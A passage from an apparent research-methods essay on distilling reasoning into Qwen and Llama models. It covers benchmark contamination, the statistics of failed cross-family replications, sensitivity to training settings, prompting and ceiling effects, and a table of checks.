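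This is relevant to distillation because DeepSeek's 1.5B and 7B Qwen models come from Qwen2.5-Math. If such a parent has memorised part of a benchmark, its score and the gain from distillation may both be poor measures of reasoning ability. Results for a Llama pair on the same benchmark could then differ for reasons unrelated to how distillation works. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, for example, the 8B Llama's low recovery on MATH500 could be partly because the problems were not in its training data. Using problems published after both parents finished pretraining would remove this possibility.

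### How to read a failed replication

When a result appears in one model family but not in another, it may not generalize, or the evidence may be too weak to tell. A researcher who claims that the families differ therefore has to test the difference itself. Suppose the effect is 6 points in Llama and 2 points in Qwen, each with a standard error of 2. The Llama effect is statistically significant and the Qwen effect is not, but the 4-point difference between them has a standard error of 2.8, so it is not significant either. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen runs from about −2 to 6, so the effect there could be about as large as the one measured in Llama.

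Replications often fail even when the effect is equally real in both model families. If each study has a 50% chance of detecting the effect, half the time exactly one of the two will detect it.

Training may also have been weaker in the second family. Before testing for an internal effect, a researcher should confirm that the distilled model beats its own parent on new problems and writes traces of the expected length. Work on subliminal learning shows how much training settings can matter. An earlier study suggested that transfer needs an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the size of the update for each weight. Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer with a plain optimiser, but only with a much higher learning rate. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Yet Tang and colleagues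 found transfer when they trained every weight of a Pythia model. A researcher who tried only one unsuitable setting could have mistaken the lack of transfer for a limit of the model family.

Bad prompting can similarly hide an effect, as the low score of the distilled Qwen model in Jia and Mu's study suggests. A high starting score can hide one too. If the new family's pretrained model already scores 98% on a probe, distillation can't add 10 points, whatever it changes inside the model. A harder version of the test, on which both families' pretrained models score about the same, would give the effect an equal chance to appear in each family.

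| Possible reason for the failure | Check |
|---|---|
| Too little data | Test the difference between the families and report its confidence interval |
| Weaker training | Compare each distilled model with its parent on new problems |
| Bad prompting | Reproduce the published benchmark scores of all the models |
| No room for the effect | Compare the parents' scores, and use a harder test if one is near the maximum |
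| A real limit | Change the suspected cause within one family and see whether the effect follows |

The last check is worth the extra training once the others have found nothing wrong. A researcher might suspect that distillation strengthens a backtracking direction only in parent models whose pretraining included worked solutions with corrections. To test this within one family, the researcher could continue pretraining Llama on such text, then distill both this version and the original with the same traces. A third copy should continue pretraining on the same amount of unrelated text, because extra training alone could change how the model responds to distillation.
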